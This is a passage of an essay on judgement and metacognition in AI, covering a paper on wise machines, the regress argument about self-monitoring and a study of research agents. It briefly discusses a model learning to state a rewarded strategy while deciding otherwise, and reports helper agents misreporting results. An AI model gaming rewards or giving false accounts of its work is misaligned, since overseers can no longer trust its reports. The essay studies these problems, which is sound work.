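*Imagining and building wise machines*, whose authors include Mitchell, describes judgement in terms that engineers could try to build. It treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that nobody can solve by calculation, perhaps because the values involved have no common scale, or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People have plenty of rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules often conflict. Wisdom includes managing them, which involves three processes:

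- **Seeking inputs:** finding the information a strategy needs. In Meehl's example, this could mean phoning the professor.
- **Resolving conflicts:** choosing between strategies that give different advice, such as trusting one's own opinion or trusting an expert.
- **Monitoring outcomes:** checking that the result is plausible. A prediction that a man with a newly broken leg will spend the evening at the cinema should fail this check.

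The paper gives the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his expertise applies to such an unusual case, and adopts his view. A confidence score would help her with only the first step. She might learn from it that she has a 60% chance of being right, but not whom to ask or whether to believe him. The paper notes that existing tests of metacognition in AI have concentrated on confidence, usually in well-defined laboratory tasks.

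Ordinary training may not produce this ability, because it rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. Suppose developers reward a model for referring difficult cases to a specialist, and most of the difficult cases in training have long descriptions. The model may learn to refer cases with long descriptions. It would then often make the same decisions as a wise person without being wise, and it would miss a difficult case described in one sentence.

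The paper also considers the more pessimistic possibility that no amount of training would give current models human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language would teach a squirrel to talk. The reason given is that language models produce one token at a time, and later layers of the network don't feed back into earlier ones. This argument is weaker, because each token goes back into the model's input, so a model that writes out its reasoning can respond to what it has written. The paper also accepts that models show some planning, for instance when they rhyme.

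One proposed remedy is to train a model first to recognise which strategy a situation requires, and then to carry it out. Another is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only if both are right. The paper also lists more speculative changes. A system could pause at fixed points and seek outside checks if its confidence was low. It could keep a reliability score for each of its sources and lower the score when a source led to errors. A separate module could choose between strategies, and independently trained systems could cross-examine one another before giving a final answer.

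If developers reward a model for the strategy it states, the model could learn to write "I should consult a specialist" whenever that earns a reward, while choosing its answer in some other way. The paper cites evidence that models' explanations don't always match the reasoning that produced their answers. Developers would also need to test models on unfamiliar cases in which the right strategy and a shortcut lead to different answers.

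Managing strategies well doesn't guarantee good aims. Most psychological accounts of wisdom include concern for others, and people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. The paper suggests only that wise AI might share this concern. Without it, a machine could recognise that an action doesn't serve the people it affects and take it anyway, as a surgeon might knowingly perform unnecessary operations.

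### Genuine or imitated metacognition

Researchers still disagree about whether language models have metacognition or only imitate it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and leaves the question open. It cites some studies that found reflective behaviour resembling metacognition, and others that found models were far from judging their own confidence effectively.

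Part of the dispute is about terminology. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term. Many researchers apply it to any model that reflects on an answer and revises it, while some require a model to evaluate its competence from its internal representations. A model could revise its answers whenever someone asked without being able to identify which ones had been wrong.

The charge of imitation can mean that a model only repeats what people tend to write when they are unsure. If that fully explained models' choices, those choices would not depend on the models' own internal activity. Kumaran's steering experiment showed that Gemma's choices did depend on it, and Ackerman's games suggest the same for some other models. Copying therefore does not fully explain those models' choices on those tasks, although many of the things models write about themselves may still be copied phrases.

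The charge can also mean that a model feels no doubt. None of these experiments can settle that, and a functionalist would say the patient's safety doesn't depend on it.

Human self-reports are an uncertain standard for judging whether a machine's metacognition is genuine. *Imagining and building wise machines* describes a theory that people can't observe the reasons for their decisions, and instead infer them afterwards from what they did. A radiologist who says she hesitated because of a shadow near the heart might then be giving a plausible explanation that she inferred afterwards. If the theory is right, genuine metacognition would have to differ from imitation in how closely a report matches whatever caused the behaviour, since people wouldn't be looking inwards any more than machines are.

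### The regress argument

A more general objection is that a program that monitors itself has only moved the problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every algorithm has limits beyond which it fails.
2. To detect when a program has passed its limits, engineers add a monitor.
3. The monitor is also an algorithm, so it has limits too, and it may fail without any warning.
4. A second monitor could watch the first, but it would need a third, and so on without end.

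Adding monitors can't by itself guarantee that a system will detect all its failures, because nothing checks the last monitor. Monitors are still useful. If a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 X-rays and a monitor catches 80 of them, the patients are much better off, although the remaining 20 errors are a reason to be careful.

The first step is also too strong. Some checks are simple enough to be right every time, at least if the hardware works. A program that sorts names may contain a mistake, but a few lines of code can check whether the result contains the same names in alphabetical order. Reading an X-ray is different because no simple test shows whether a diagnosis is right.

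People face the same regress. The radiologist relies on a feeling that something is wrong, which may not come. She could ask herself how far to trust that feeling, but she might misjudge that too, as most of the bail judges apparently did. The argument applies to people even if human thought isn't an algorithm, as some philosophers would object, because it only requires that whatever does the monitoring can fail.

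Independent checks reduce the risk but do not end the regress. In the table, each monitor alone misses 20 of the 100 errors. The middle column assumes that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. The right-hand column assumes that every monitor misses the same ten errors, all on newborns, because the monitors were all trained on data from adults, and that their other mistakes are unrelated.

| Number of monitors | Errors missed, unrelated mistakes | Errors missed, shared blind spot |
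|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |

With a shared blind spot, the third monitor catches almost no additional errors. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem, because each one misses 20 errors in both columns. Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of the 900 correct readings, three together flag about 128.

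Checks therefore help most when they fail for different reasons. A paediatrician may catch what a second radiologist who specialises in adults would miss. The patient's later health is also a check, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. Relying on it is close to what Smith meant by deferring to the world. But it comes late, and someone still has to notice the outcome and interpret it correctly.

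### Agents that rejected their own papers

Research is a good test of judgement because researchers have to recognise when an approach isn't working, with no rule to go by. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted by human researchers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas of language models. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that works on tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

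The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Trehan and Chopra had reported in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026) that three of their four attempts at automated research failed during implementation or evaluation, so finishing was an achievement. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

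The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that the agents lacked judgement about what good research requires, creative responses to setbacks and the ability to abandon a failing approach. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detector and abandoned them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that this kind of detector couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

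The agents noticed many of the problems. Each could send drafts to a separate reviewer, which ran as part of the same system and saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance. When it reviewed the detector paper, it objected, much as Nguyen later did, that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't prove that nothing would work. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but they never rethought the projects. The reviewer had listed the most serious objections among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

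In the terms used for the chatbots, monitoring worked better than control. But it is hard to tell how good the monitoring was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The actual reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright. Monitoring succeeded more clearly when helper agents misreported results. Kirgis and colleagues found five such cases, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, caught them all.

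Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the study's design. They repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw much the same failures. No human researchers worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show how many people would have changed course in six days.

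The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to decline. At the original deadline, both reported that their own review was a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
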